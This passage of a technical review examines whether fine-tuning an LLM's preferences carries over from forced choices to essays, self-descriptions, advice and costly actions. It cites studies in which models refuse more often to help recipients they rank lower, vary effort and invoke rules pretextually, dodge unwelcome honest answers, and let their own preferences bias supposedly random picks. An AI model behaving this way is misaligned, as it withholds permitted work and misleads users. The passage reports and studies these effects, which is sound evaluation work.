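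The test menus were new, but their portfolios lie well inside the range of the training data. Their returns run from 2% to 18% and their standard deviations from 10% to 55%, while the training grid had finer steps and extended to returns of 26% and standard deviations of 80%. The experiment is therefore a strong test of generalization to new pairs but a weaker test of generalization to new outcomes. The formula explains 99.9% of the variation in the first model's gaps and 99.4% in the second's, so each model probably learned something close to it instead of a separate score for each portfolio. The experiment didn't test whether either model would apply the formula to an expected loss or a return of 40%.

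### Coherence had to be trained separately

The same two models also allow a test of coherence. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio with a lower return and more risk than both others, and measured D, the resulting change in the log odds between the original two. Their index is

$$I = \frac{2}{1+e^{|D|}}$$

The index I equals 1 if adding a third portfolio leaves the odds between the original two unchanged. If the original two were evenly matched, adding the third raises the share of one of them to 1 − I/2, counting only choices between those two. For example, with an index of 0.8, an even split becomes 60 to 40.

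The researchers first trained models with a simpler loss built around the target gap. These models came just as close to the target β, but the useless third portfolio changed their odds considerably. The final loss added penalties for several kinds of incoherence, including cycles, unequal treatment of identical portfolios and changes in the odds when a worse option is added.

| Target β | Loss | Recovered β | Irrelevant-option index | An even choice becomes | Approximate shift in utility |
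|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | Before training | 0.0091 | 0.920 | 54 to 46 | 4.2 |
| 0.0045 | Simpler loss | 0.0045 | 0.587 | 71 to 29 | 1.3 |
| 0.0045 | With invariance penalties | 0.0046 | 0.800 | 60 to 40 | 0.6 |
| 0.0001 | Simpler loss | 0.0001 | 0.355 | 82 to 18 | 2.1 |
| 0.0001 | With invariance penalties | 0.0001 | 0.948 | 53 to 47 | 0.1 |

Reaching the target β did not by itself make the choices coherent. The index reached 0.800 and 0.948 only after Buchanan and Foster trained for it directly, so these scores are evidence that training can produce this kind of coherence on new menus, but not that training a new preference also produces it. For the lower target, the final run also used a different κ than the simpler run, and probably more data and more passes through it, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the penalties.

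For the target of 0.0045, transitivity fell from 0.999 under the simpler loss to 0.958 with the penalties, even though the loss penalized cycles. Five of the 120 triples in which the first two choices implied the third ended in a cycle. The two scores must come from different sets of triples, because 120 triples can't average 0.999, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

The untuned model's index of 0.920, better than all but one of the tuned scores, makes its valuation look more stable than it is. D is a change in log odds, so it equals κ times the change in utility. The untuned model has a κ of only 0.04 and hardly favours any portfolio strongly, so its odds have little room to change. Dividing D by κ gives the last column of the table, in percentage points of expected return. These figures are rough because they treat the average index as if every menu had that value. On this measure,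 the third option shifted the untuned model's valuation by about 4 points, more than in any tuned model. The change in odds matters most to a user who samples answers, while the change in utility is a better guide to how often the model's top choice would change.

The scale of the target gaps has a similar effect. Buchanan and Foster trained three otherwise identical models toward a β of 0.0001 with κ set to 1, 2 and 4, and the index fell from 0.948 to 0.857 to 0.496. They attribute the drop to greater sensitivity to the content of each option. Part of it follows directly from raising κ, since a utility shift of 0.1 points would give an index of about 0.90 at a κ of 2 and 0.80 at a κ of 4. The observed scores are lower, so the utility shift also grew, to roughly 0.14 and 0.28 points. Training a model to choose more decisively therefore made it less coherent in this respect, and axiom scores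 from models with different values of κ shouldn't be compared without adjusting for κ.

The experiment covers one 8B model, one kind of decision and one-token answers. A robustness appendix varies the wording of the questions and lets models reason first, but only for untuned models. Its results suggest that the tuned models should be tested the same way. When the portfolios appeared in a compact, table-like layout instead of full sentences, the untuned Llama model's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, and a third wording gave 0.0058. In the earlier choice, the compact layout lowers the required return from 16.0% to 10.1%, about as large a change as fine-tuning toward a β of 0.0001 produced. However, the model also responded only half as strongly to differences in return with this layout, so this β is imprecise.

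When the untuned model reasoned before answering, its β fell to 0.0050 and its preference for the first option rose from 0.17 to 2.63 logits. With identical portfolios, a preference of 2.63 logits means odds of almost 14 to 1 in favor of the first.

### How much depends on the question format

The drop with the compact layout fits a wider objection that fitted preferences partly measure the format of the question. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. They reversed the answer scale, or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. Neither change affects the meaning of a question, yet all five models changed some of their answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of people in 15 countries.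 Khan and colleagues also report that the main findings of Mazeika and colleagues did not replicate when a model could answer that it was indifferent.

Mazeika and colleagues had tested the robustness of the utilities they fitted for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They changed the language, phrasing, option labels and details such as capitalization and typing errors, and placed the question after software logs. The utilities fitted to the different versions correlated strongly, while randomly generated utilities did not.

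The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look. A high correlation over a varied list leaves room for many changed answers. If two sets of utilities follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the share of pairs that they rank in opposite orders is

$$\frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi}$$

At a correlation of 0.95, 10% of pairs reverse order, and at 0.99, 4.5% still do. Most reversals occur between outcomes with similar utilities, and contested policy questions often involve such outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues also kept the forced choice between two options in all their checks, whereas Khan and colleagues changed the form of the answer.

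Other experiments suggest that some changes of format matter much more than others. In their comparisons of countries, Trhlik and colleagues collected 63,000 answers from Llama-3.3-70B for each wording of the instructions. Paraphrasing the instructions shifted the preferences far less than changing the writing task did. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), which tested eight models on 18 dilemmas, found a larger effect from translation. Translating the dilemmas into English changed the choice shares by about 0.20 on average and reversed between two and six choices per model. This is hard to reconcile with the strong correlations across languages that Mazeika and colleagues report, although a set of 18 dilemmas has fewer of the easy comparisons that keep agreement high.

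It is harder to tell whether a model is indifferent between two outcomes. A result from Buchanan and Foster partly supports treating a constant "A" answer as a sign of indifference. In seven untuned models, position never decided the choice when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It decided 14% of choices that traded return against risk, and 42% of choices between portfolios of equal utility. But a strong preference for one position can also hide a real preference between the outcomes, and *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* warns that averaging over both orders makes this look the same as indifference.

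A change in the model's preference for an option letter can distort a refit of its utility function. Suppose a model prefers x to y by 0.5 logits and the letter A to B by 3 logits. It picks x 97% of the time when x is option A and 8% of the time when x is option B, for an average of 52%. If fine-tuning removes only the preference for A, the model picks x 62% of the time in both orders. A Thurstonian fit to the averaged answers would then show a larger utility gap between x and y, although the model's preference between them hasn't changed. Averaging the logit gaps across the two orders, instead of the probabilities, avoids this error but requires access to the logits.

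At least one version of the refit should also allow "no preference" as an answer, though the result will depend on the model. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers in scenarios meant to reveal preferences, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models still mostly chose a side, while versions of an 8B Mistral model gave neutral answers in nearly all of them. If the tuned model agrees with the panel only when it has to pick a letter, and otherwise reports no preference, training has changed how it breaks ties.

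The most direct way to deal with these effects is to fit utilities for the original and tuned models in several formats, including some not used in training, and to compare them only within the same format. An outcome's utility has moved reliably if it changes toward the target in every format. The formats should cover a wide range of topics, since Khan and colleagues found that a model's agreement with a culture on a few dimensions poorly predicted its agreement on others. Even then, this method tests only the models' answers to questions about preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites a study by Yamin and colleagues that inferred preferences from models' choices instead of their statements and found only moderate coherence.

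## Testing open-ended opinions and essays

Fitted utilities summarize one-letter answers, however the questions are worded. Most users never ask for one. They ask a model for things like its opinion of a carbon tax or a column about one, so a change in the model's choices matters to them only if it also changes what the model writes.

### Why a trained letter may leave an essay unchanged

A model writes an essay one token at a time. The probability of a text y with T tokens, given a prompt x, is

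$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The probability of a short column is a product of several hundred factors, one for each token. Training on forced choices directly changes only the probability of the first token, and only after prompts that ask for "A" or "B". The token probabilities in an essay depend on the same weights, so they may change too, but the loss doesn't require it.

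A column can change sides even if most of these factors stay the same. Suppose the column so far ends with "Congress should", and the original model continues with "pass" 30% of the time and "reject" 70% of the time. The rest of the column then argues for whichever word the model chose. If training moved the forced choices by 1 logit in favour of the tax and the whole shift carried over, the model would choose "pass" 54% of the time. If a third of the shift carried over, it would choose "pass" 37% of the time. The term that Mazeika and colleagues add to protect the model's other abilities may reduce the carry-over.

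A model whose ranking has changed may also write an essay that takes no position, because it habitually refuses or argues both sides, so such an essay is not evidence that the old preference survived. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test and its four answer options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", without telling them to pick one. No model picked an option every time, and several never did. In a sample of 100 answers without a valid pick, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 argued both sides.

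Another 22% of the sampled answers argued for one side without picking an option. A model can argue for a side that it doesn't choose, sometimes because the prompt asks it to. Most models will write a speech against the carbon tax if asked, regardless of how they rank the policy. An essay test therefore needs prompts that don't specify which side to argue.

### Forced and free answers before any training

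Röttger and colleagues also showed early on that a model can express opposite opinions in multiple-choice and open-ended formats. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and a 7B model from Mistral, using ten prompts per proposition in each format. The multiple-choice prompts made the model pick one of the four options, while the open-ended prompts told it to write a text, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance. GPT-3.5 agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions under most of the multiple-choice prompts but disagreed with them under most of the open-ended ones. The Mistral model did the same on 23 propositions.

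Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. This suggests a habit of answering as well as a difference of opinion, since the models may tend to agree when they pick an option or to object when they write. This habit may also explain a political shift that Röttger and colleagues report. On economic propositions, about two thirds of GPT-3.5's changes and 70% of Mistral's went from left to right. A model that goes from agreeing to disagreeing with a left-wing proposition moves to the right, so the direction of the shift depends partly on the wording of the test's propositions. Asking about each policy in both a positive and a negative form would separate the habit from the opinion.

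These models date from 2023, and newer results are mixed. Trhlik and colleagues found broadly stable rankings, but Nair and Wang found a weak link between short and long answers.

Base models, which are trained only to continue text, also show different political leanings in different formats. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) scored them near the political centre on three orientation tests but found a mild leftward lean on three measures of free text. He suggests that the models' often incoherent answers may add noise to the tests.

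Researchers still use the forced-choice format because it is easy to score. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the Political Compass Test while acknowledging that its fixed choices miss the views models express in open-ended answers. The paper partly defends this choice by citing Rozado's earlier finding that models lean the same way on different tests. But political orientation tests generally offer only fixed options, so agreement among them doesn't show that models' essays would lean the same way.

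Each format needs its own measurement before fine-tuning. If a tuned model's essays contradict its letters on a third of all topics, the original model's essays may have done so too.

### Designing an essay test

The essay prompts first have to match the forced-choice questions. A forced choice compares two outcomes, while an essay usually takes a position on one policy, so the simplest match is a forced choice between the policy and "no change". For example, the forced choice offers "The United States introduces a carbon tax" and "no change", and the essay prompt asks whether the United States should introduce a carbon tax. Some topics should come from the training set and others from the held-out outcomes. Otherwise, if the opinions in the essays don't change after fine-tuning, the tester can't tell whether the new topic or the new format is the reason.

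Each topic needs several prompts because a model's answer can change with the wording. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when Röttger and colleagues asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when they asked for its "view". Across their ten essay prompts, GPT-3.5 took opposite sides on 13 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 10. A tester can ask for a blog post, a newspaper column, a podcast script and a reply to a friend, with half the prompts proposing the policy and half opposing it. Some prompts should demand a clear stance, to reveal preferences that the model's usual balanced answers would hide. Others should leave the model free to stay neutral, because only these show what an ordinary user would read.

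The original and tuned models then write many essays per prompt at the sampling settings that users get. The control is again a third model, trained on the same forced choices but toward the preferences it already had. It is needed here because training on one-letter answers may itself lead a model to write shorter essays, or even to answer an essay prompt with a single letter. The tester should count single-letter replies separately instead of calling them neutral.

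Judges receive the essays in random order, without knowing which model wrote them, and label each as for the policy, against it or neither. A language model can do most of the labeling if people check a sample. Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, and two of the researchers labeled 200 answers by hand. They disagreed on only five, and GPT-4 matched the final labels for 99% of Mistral's answers and all of GPT-3.5's. However, the prompts had demanded a clear stance, and only ten of the 200 answers were labeled "neither". The check therefore provides little evidence about a judge's accuracy on balanced essays, which are harder to label and more common when the prompt doesn't demand a side.

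Having the panel's simulated citizens write essays is also useful, because their votes give a target for the answer letters but not for how often an essay should stay neutral.

### A worked example

Suppose the panel opposes a carbon tax and the original model supports it. Each model writes 20 essays for each of ten prompts. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Model | Picks the tax over no change | Essays for | Neither | Essays against | Essay score |
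|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 90 | 80 | 30 | 0.30 |
| Trained on its own preferences | 70% | 87 | 80 | 33 | 0.27 |
| Trained on the panel's votes | 40% | 72 | 80 | 48 | 0.12 |

The essay score is the number of essays for the tax minus the number against, divided by 200. It runs from −1 to 1. To put the forced choices on the same scale, the tester takes the share for the tax minus the share for no change, which is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 before training on the panel's votes and 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 after. The letters moved by 0.60 toward the panel and the essays by 0.18, so the transfer ratio is 0.18/0.60, or 0.30. The control's essays moved by 0.03 although its letters stayed the same. Measured against the control, the ratio is

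$$R_{\text{essay}} = \frac{0.27 - 0.12}{0.40 - (-0.20)} = 0.25$$

Much of the gap between letters and essays comes from the 40% of essays that take no side. Among the other 120, support for the tax is 72.5% in the control and 60% in the model trained on the panel's votes. On the same scale as before, these shares are 0.45 and 0.20, which gives a ratio of 0.25/0.60, or 0.42. The lower ratio, which includes the neutral essays, describes the change a reader of all the essays would notice. The higher ratio describes how far the expressed opinions moved, but it is reliable only if the share of neutral essays stays about the same. If training had replaced essays opposing the tax with neutral ones, support among the remaining essays would have risen even though no more essays supported the tax.

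Testing essays on one topic is not enough. If all essays were independent, the difference of 0.15 between the control and the tuned model would have a standard error of about 0.075. The real uncertainty is larger because each prompt has 20 essays, so resampling should draw whole prompts rather than individual essays.

Ratios for single topics also become unstable where the letters hardly shifted. Suppose that on interest rates both the letters and the essays shifted by 0.04, after subtracting any change in the control. The ratio for that topic is 1, and averaging it with the carbon tax ratio gives 0.63, which makes the transfer look strong. Dividing the total essay shift by the total letter shift gives (0.15 + 0.04)/(0.60 + 0.04), or 0.30. This is the better summary, but the single-topic ratios are more useful for finding topics where the essays did not shift with the letters.

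### Political training on written text

The first political fine-tuning projects that researchers evaluated on free text also trained the models on text. Agiza and colleagues did this, as did Chen and colleagues, who studied one political topic at a time. Success in such projects shows that training on text can change a model's essays, but not that training on answer letters can.

*PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) trained two small open-weight models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, toward the left or the right. The data started with posts from Truth Social, which has a conservative audience, and from left-leaning Reddit forums. A larger model wrote an instruction to go with each post, which gave 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples. For DPO, it also wrote contrasting replies to the same instruction. In one right-leaning pair, the chosen reply describes the consequences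 of President Biden's policies as devastating, and the rejected one describes the policies' benefits.

GPT-4 then rated the models' replies during training from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right). The replies and the models' positions on the Political Compass Test both moved in the intended direction. But the test prompts asked about the Republican Party, Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and the model's own ideology, with the last question listed twice. Political posts on social media often discuss these subjects, so the prompts tested the models on familiar subjects in the trained format.

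Agiza and colleagues found that training on unstructured text, without the instructions, was an inefficient way to shift the model's position on the test. Apparently, political content alone was not enough, and the model also had to be trained to give it as an answer.

In one of their sample answers, a Llama model strongly agreed that controlling inflation is more important than controlling unemployment. Its reasons were stagnant wages, people left behind and a more equitable economy, which are more typical of the left than the proposition is. A score for agreement alone would miss this, so a judge should look at the model's reasons as well as the side it takes. The reasons also help show what training changed, because a model that has learned a general valuation rule should give new arguments as well as new conclusions.

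Rozado built two models of this kind, LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT. According to *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), the left-wing model was trained on 34,434 pieces of text (7.6 million tokens), including magazine articles, book excerpts and synthetic answers to political questions. The right-wing model was trained on 31,848 pieces (6.8 million tokens). The 10,196 training questions in the citizen-assembly experiment have one answer token each, so the left-wing model's training text contains roughly 750 times as many tokens as the assembly model's training answers.

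Rozado first gave the two models four political orientation tests, and both had shifted as intended, so training on text had changed their answers in a fixed format. This is some evidence that answers in the two formats have a common source, but training on answer letters might not change written text as easily.

In 2025, he added three measures of free text. He had the models write policy recommendations and comments on 290 politicians, judges and journalists. GPT-4o mini labelled the recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning and rated the sentiment toward each person. For the third measure, he counted two-word phrases that members of one party in Congress use far more than members of the other, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "balanced budget" for Republicans.

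Both models wrote recommendations mostly in line with their training and described their own side more favourably. But RightWingGPT's vocabulary was only slightly closer to that of Republicans, while LeftWingGPT clearly favoured Democratic phrases. Rozado suggests that Republican phrases may simply be rarer in everyday language. The phrase count is still informative, since across 48 news outlets it correlated at 0.80 with independent ratings of their bias. However, the uneven result shows that a model can change sides without adopting the new side's vocabulary, so counting words may underestimate a change of stance.

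### Free answers after the citizen-assembly training

Mazeika and colleagues trained on forced choices and also ran a small test with free answers. The model responded in its own words to questions such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum it would save from a fire. The researchers measured how often it named the option with the highest utility, using the utilities fitted to its forced choices. They call this share utility maximization, and it exceeded 60% in the largest models they tested.

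For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of free answers that matched the model's utilities was 36.6% before training on the assembly's votes and 30.0% after. Mazeika and colleagues describe utility maximization as mostly preserved and take this as a sign that the model still uses its utilities. The result bears on whether training gave the model a new ranking of outcomes or only changed which letters it picks in forced choices. If a new ranking guided both the choices and the free answers, the share should stay about the same. If only the letters changed, the share should fall, because the free answers would still follow the old ranking and match the new utilities less often.

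The drop of 6.6 percentage points fits either account. Its size is also uncertain because the test description gives the number of questions only as N. If the two scores are treated as independent, the drop would be about one standard error with 100 questions and about three with 1,000. Even before training, nearly two thirds of the model's free answers named something other than its highest-utility option. This leaves little room to detect a loss, so a larger model would be a better subject.

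More importantly, a score against one set of utilities can't show whether the free answers follow the old ranking or the new one. The 30.0% was presumably measured against utilities fitted after training. Scoring the same answers against the old utilities too would help. In an invented case with 200 questions, the old and new utilities have the same top option in 120 and different ones in 80.

| Free answers of the trained model | If they follow the old ranking | If they follow the new ranking |
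|---|---|---|
| Same top option (120 questions): name it | 48 | 36 |
| Different top options (80 questions): name the new one | 12 | 24 |
| Different top options (80 questions): name the old one | 28 | 6 |
| Score with new utilities | 30% | 30% |
| Score with old utilities | 38% | 21% |

The score with the new utilities is 30% in both columns, although the free answers behave in opposite ways. Only the 80 questions with different top options separate the two cases. The original model may already name some of the new top options, so the tester should run the same count on its answers.

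A question about paintings is also informative only if the assembly's votes changed how the model ranks paintings. If they did not, the same painting ranks first under the old and new utilities, and the answer shows at most that the model's free-text answers still match its lettered choices on a topic that training didn't affect. Questions about the policies whose utilities changed most would be a much stronger test.

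### Training on survey letters

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) comes closer to a direct test. Jo trained Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a very small model, on about 1,050 US survey questions from OpinionQA. The soft target for each option letter was the share of people who chose that answer. The average error, measured as a Wasserstein distance, was 0.22 for the original model and 0.13 for the trained model on new questions, almost as low as its 0.12 on the training questions.

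But Jo reports no discernible difference between free-form answers from the trained model and those from the original. This is evidence against a dramatic change, but the comparison was qualitative, so it could have missed a shift as large as the one in the worked example, where support for the tax fell from 75% to 60% of the essays that took a side.

Part of the explanation may be that training changed the letter answers less in substance than the drop in error suggests. Jo also tried a simpler correction, which divides all of the original model's logits by one constant. This makes the model less certain but keeps its options in the same order. It reduced the average error to 0.17, achieving more than half of the improvement that training did. If much of the effect of training was also to make the model less certain, there was little new opinion to carry over into an essay.

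In a second experiment, Jo trained the same model on open questions from *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess the most common answers of 100 people. For example, when asked to name something people read besides books, 49 of the 100 answered "magazines". Here the loss covered every token of the short answers. The model improved somewhat on new questions, but Jo found that it lost its creative abilities. The number of training questions was similar, about 870, so the amount of data probably doesn't explain why only this training visibly changed the model's free text. The experiments differ in more than answer length, but the contrast fits the idea that training on words spreads to other writing more easily than training on letters.

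### Self-descriptions after training on choices

The most encouraging results show that training a model's choices can also change how it describes itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risk-seeking decisions. Asked how they would describe their predisposition when choosing between two lotteries, the models answered "Risk-seeking".

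The same paper presents the result as evidence that models have privileged access to their own internals. A simpler explanation is that training may strengthen a general association with risk, which makes the model pick gambles and also makes the word "risk-seeking" more likely, without the model using any information about itself. In a follow-up, Wang and colleagues let the model learn the risky behaviour only through a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to its activations, and it still showed awareness of the tendency. This finding is compatible with both explanations.

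Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights on the attributes of each option. In choosing a flat, for example, price might count three times as much as size. The models could then report the weights accurately without seeing their own choices, and further training improved the reports. A general association can't easily explain this result, because no stock character comes with a random set of weights, so the reports must reflect something specific that the models learned.

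For preference fine-tuning, this suggests that training on choices can affect free-text answers when the question is about the trained tendency itself. An essay on carbon taxes is a harder case, because the prompt doesn't mention the model's choices, and habits of balance and style compete with the new preference. A model can also describe itself in a way that conflicts with its stated opinions. In a sample from *PoliTune*, a left-tuned Mistral model called itself a libertarian, yet described public education as a fundamental right for all children. Testers should therefore score self-descriptions and opinions separately.

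The portfolio models of Buchanan and Foster could be used to test self-description against a known number. A tester could ask each model in plain words what return it would need to accept a given increase in risk, then compare the answer with the return its choices imply. If a tuned model picks portfolios according to its target but still gives the figure that fitted the original model's choices, the new preference does not extend to its written answers.

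## Testing actions and costly choices

A model fine-tuned to oppose a carbon tax may write columns against it and still advise a donor to support a group that campaigns for it. Users now ask models to make recommendations, plans and purchases, and developers give models tools that run software or send money. Fine-tuning that changes only a model's written opinions would make little difference to these tasks.

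Four kinds of behaviour need separate tests, because a preference can affect one but not another. The table pairs each test with a control, which is a change to the prompt that should alter the behaviour whatever the model prefers.

| Behaviour | Test | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Saying which outcome is better | A donor asks which of two causes to support | State that the donor cares most about one of them |
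| Choosing a task and then doing it | The model picks one of two reports to summarize, each for a different campaign, and writes the summary | Make one report ten times as long |
| Giving something up for an outcome | The model can spend points it has won in a game to fund a cause | Raise the price of the cause |
| Working harder for an outcome | The model writes a grant abstract, and success funds a cause | Ask for its best work |

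Without the control, a null result could mean either that the preference doesn't influence the behaviour or that nothing in the prompt does. If a plain request for more effort doesn't improve an abstract, there is little reason to expect a promised donation to improve it.

It makes sense to run these tests first on models without preference fine-tuning. If a model's original preferences don't affect how hard it works, a tester can't assume that preferences added by fine-tuning will. Fine-tuning might create a link between preferences and effort, but that would need separate evidence.

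### Advice and choices made for a user

Forced choices predict advice better than they predict other behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues measured five frontier models' preferences among 72 possible donation recipients, using two independent methods that agreed closely. They then had the models advise simulated users. All five tended to recommend the recipients they had ranked higher, without being instructed to act on their preferences.

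Giving such advice is similar to making a forced choice, since both involve judging which option is better. But the advice can influence where real money goes, and an edited preference is most likely to show up in it. A test should include users whose stated priorities conflict with the model's ranking, as Slama and colleagues did. Otherwise, the tester can't tell whether the model is following its own ranking or the user's.

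All five models also refused more often to recommend recipients they ranked lower. Testers of a tuned model should count refusals separately from recommendations, because training could reduce support for a cause by making the model decline to discuss it.

A model's explanation for a refusal may not reveal the cause. The experimenters also asked yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, a reading benchmark, and told the models that the work would benefit a given recipient. They counted the attempts each model needed to give a valid answer. One model needed more attempts for recipients it ranked lower (a rank correlation of 0.69), while another needed more for those it ranked higher (−0.54). The first model also cited a rule against cheating more often when the recipient ranked low, though the questions came from the same set.

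A model's preferences can also influence its choice when the user has asked for a random one. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to settle a dispute between friends by picking one of two activities at random. In separate conversations, the models rated how much they liked each activity. The correlation between a model's rating of an activity and how often it picked that activity was 0.82 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.61 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models had a coin-flipping tool, the correlations fell to 0.13 and −0.02, neither reliably different from zero.

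These picks may partly reflect a judgement about what the friends would enjoy. Betley and colleagues also collected ratings of how good each activity would be for the user, which correlated strongly with the models' own preferences. After controlling for user benefit, the preference ratings still predicted the picks for GPT-5.5 and Gemini. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the user-benefit ratings predicted the picks better than the preference ratings did. A study of fine-tuned models should collect both ratings, because training toward a panel's votes could change either.

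### Choosing a task and then doing it

In most preference experiments, the model's answer has no consequences for it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, 20 models from ten providers must carry out whatever they choose. Each model names its choice on the first line of its response and then starts the work.

In one of its experiments, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as 5 or 10 temperature conversions. Some tasks were tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, like inventing metaphors. At similar output lengths, models generally chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. This gap grew with the models' general capability.

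Another experiment let models choose which of two questions to answer. They strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome. The paper reports the effect as −310 points on the Elo scale, which comes from chess ratings. The corresponding probability is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{310/400}} \approx 0.14$$

so a model would pick such a question about 14% of the time over an otherwise similar one at the scale's reference level. This pattern could matter to users, since a model that can choose its questions may leave the awkward ones unanswered.

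The last experiment used GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from real occupations. Models tended to choose professional and technical work over work in real estate. The experimenters stopped each response after 300 tokens to save money, but the models had no information about this limit when they chose.

Requiring a model to do the task it chooses makes its choices better evidence than answers about hypothetical tasks, but only to the extent that the requirement changes what it chooses. A tester can check this by offering the same pairs of tasks and telling the model it will not have to do either one.

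The preferences in these experiments are also about kinds of work, whereas preference fine-tuning usually targets states of the world. A model may avoid alphabetical sorting even if what a task achieves has no effect on its choices. A test of a model trained on the panel's votes should therefore offer two tasks that demand the same work and differ only in the outcome they serve. For instance, the model could choose whether to summarize a ten-page report for supporters of a carbon tax or one of equal length for its opponents. The tester should repeat the choice with the reports swapped between the two groups, so that a preference for one report cancels out.

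### Putting a price on a preference

Choices between options that differ in several attributes can show how much of one attribute a model would give up for another. When the model would be giving up money, economists call the amount its willingness to pay. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) estimated willingness to pay for hotel room features in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, using attributes from an earlier study of guests in Hong Kong. The rooms differed in view, floor, club access, minibar, guest smartphone, cancellation terms and price. The prompt told the model to make the user's decisions and to answer only "A" or "B".

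The attributes combine into 480 possible rooms, which the researchers paired at random into 240 choices. They then fitted a logit model, which gives each room a utility and turns the difference into a probability:

$$U = \alpha + \sum_k b_k x_k, \qquad P(A) = \frac{e^{U_A}}{e^{U_A}+e^{U_B}}$$

Here x_k is the value of attribute k, b_k is its coefficient, and α captures a general preference for one of the two positions. An extra dollar changes the utility by b_price, which should be negative. Willingness to pay for attribute k is the price increase that exactly offsets one more unit of it:

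$$\text{WTP}_k = -\frac{b_k}{b_{\text{price}}}$$

The coefficients need one conversion first. Reusens and colleagues standardized the attributes, so each fitted coefficient describes a change of one standard deviation. Half of the 480 rooms have a harbour view (coded 1) and half a city view (coded 0), which gives a standard deviation of 0.5. The five prices from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 occur equally often, with a standard deviation of about HK$566. Suppose the fitted coefficients are 0.5 for the view and −1.5 for the price. These two numbers are invented. Dividing each by its standard deviation gives 1.0 for a harbour view and −0.00265 for each Hong Kong dollar, so

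$$\text{WTP}_{\text{view}} = \frac{1.0}{0.00265} \approx \text{HK\$}377$$

If the room with the view costs HK$377 more than an otherwise identical room, the model is equally likely to choose either, apart from any position bias. The ratio of the standardized coefficients is 0.33, which is not an amount of money.

This ratio, like the β that Buchanan and Foster recovered, doesn't depend on how decisively a model chooses, so a tester can compare it before and after fine-tuning. But it becomes unstable when the price coefficient is close to zero.

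Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave interpretable estimates, generally higher than those for the human guests. The estimates rose when the prompt described a business traveller whose company paid for everything and fell when it described a student on a tight budget. A test that compares a model before and after fine-tuning therefore has to keep the description of the user fixed.

The method failed for four smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The logit fit explained little of their choices, they often chose the first option regardless of its content, and some estimates implied a preference for higher prices. This is a problem for preference fine-tuning because Mazeika and colleagues and Buchanan and Foster all trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Buchanan and Foster's tuned models did trade return against risk consistently, so training can produce consistency in the trade-offs it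 targets. A tester can't assume that such models will also be consistent when choosing between hotel rooms or policies, and should check that the price coefficient is negative before interpreting any ratio.

In the hotel study, the money belongs to an imaginary user, so the model's choices are still a form of advice. A test of whether a model will give something up needs a choice that sets back a goal the model is pursuing. *AI Revealed Preferences* describes such a test by Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck. The model plays a game in which it tries to earn points but incurs a penalty, such as shutdown, if it earns the maximum. Varying the number of points or the severity of the penalty shows where the model stops pursuing points.

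Strategic games also put a model's payoff in conflict with other outcomes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences estimated from such games with preferences estimated from standard one-shot questions. The estimates from the questions showed more concern for the partner's payoff than those from the games. Every model's estimated weight on environmental outcomes was high in the questions and substantially lower in the games. The estimated weight on inequality between the players was close to zero in both.

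If a model is trained toward a panel that values the environment, testing it only with questions could overstate the effect on costly choices. Researchers need to measure the weight it gives the environment in both questions and games, before and after training. If that weight rises as much in the games as in the questions, the change has carried over, even if the weight in the games was lower from the start.

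### Working harder for a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a preferred outcome improves a model's work. They fitted utilities for seven models in four domains. In three domains, the outcomes were saving the lives of people of a given religion, people of a given nationality, or animals of a given species. In the fourth, they were policy proposals. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident postmortems (reports on technical failures), and translated Chinese texts into English.

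In each trial, the model received two prompts with the same task. Both described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a named outcome if the model's entry won. One prompt named an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking, and the other named one from the bottom third. Three language models judged the two texts in both orders without seeing the promises, and the majority decided the winner. There were 75 comparisons for each combination of model, task and domain, for a total of 8,400.

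The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the pairs that had a winner, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The controls used the same tasks and judging procedure.

| Task | Preferred outcome beats dispreferred | Request for effort beats none | "World-class" writer beats "skilled" | Harmful outcome beats none |
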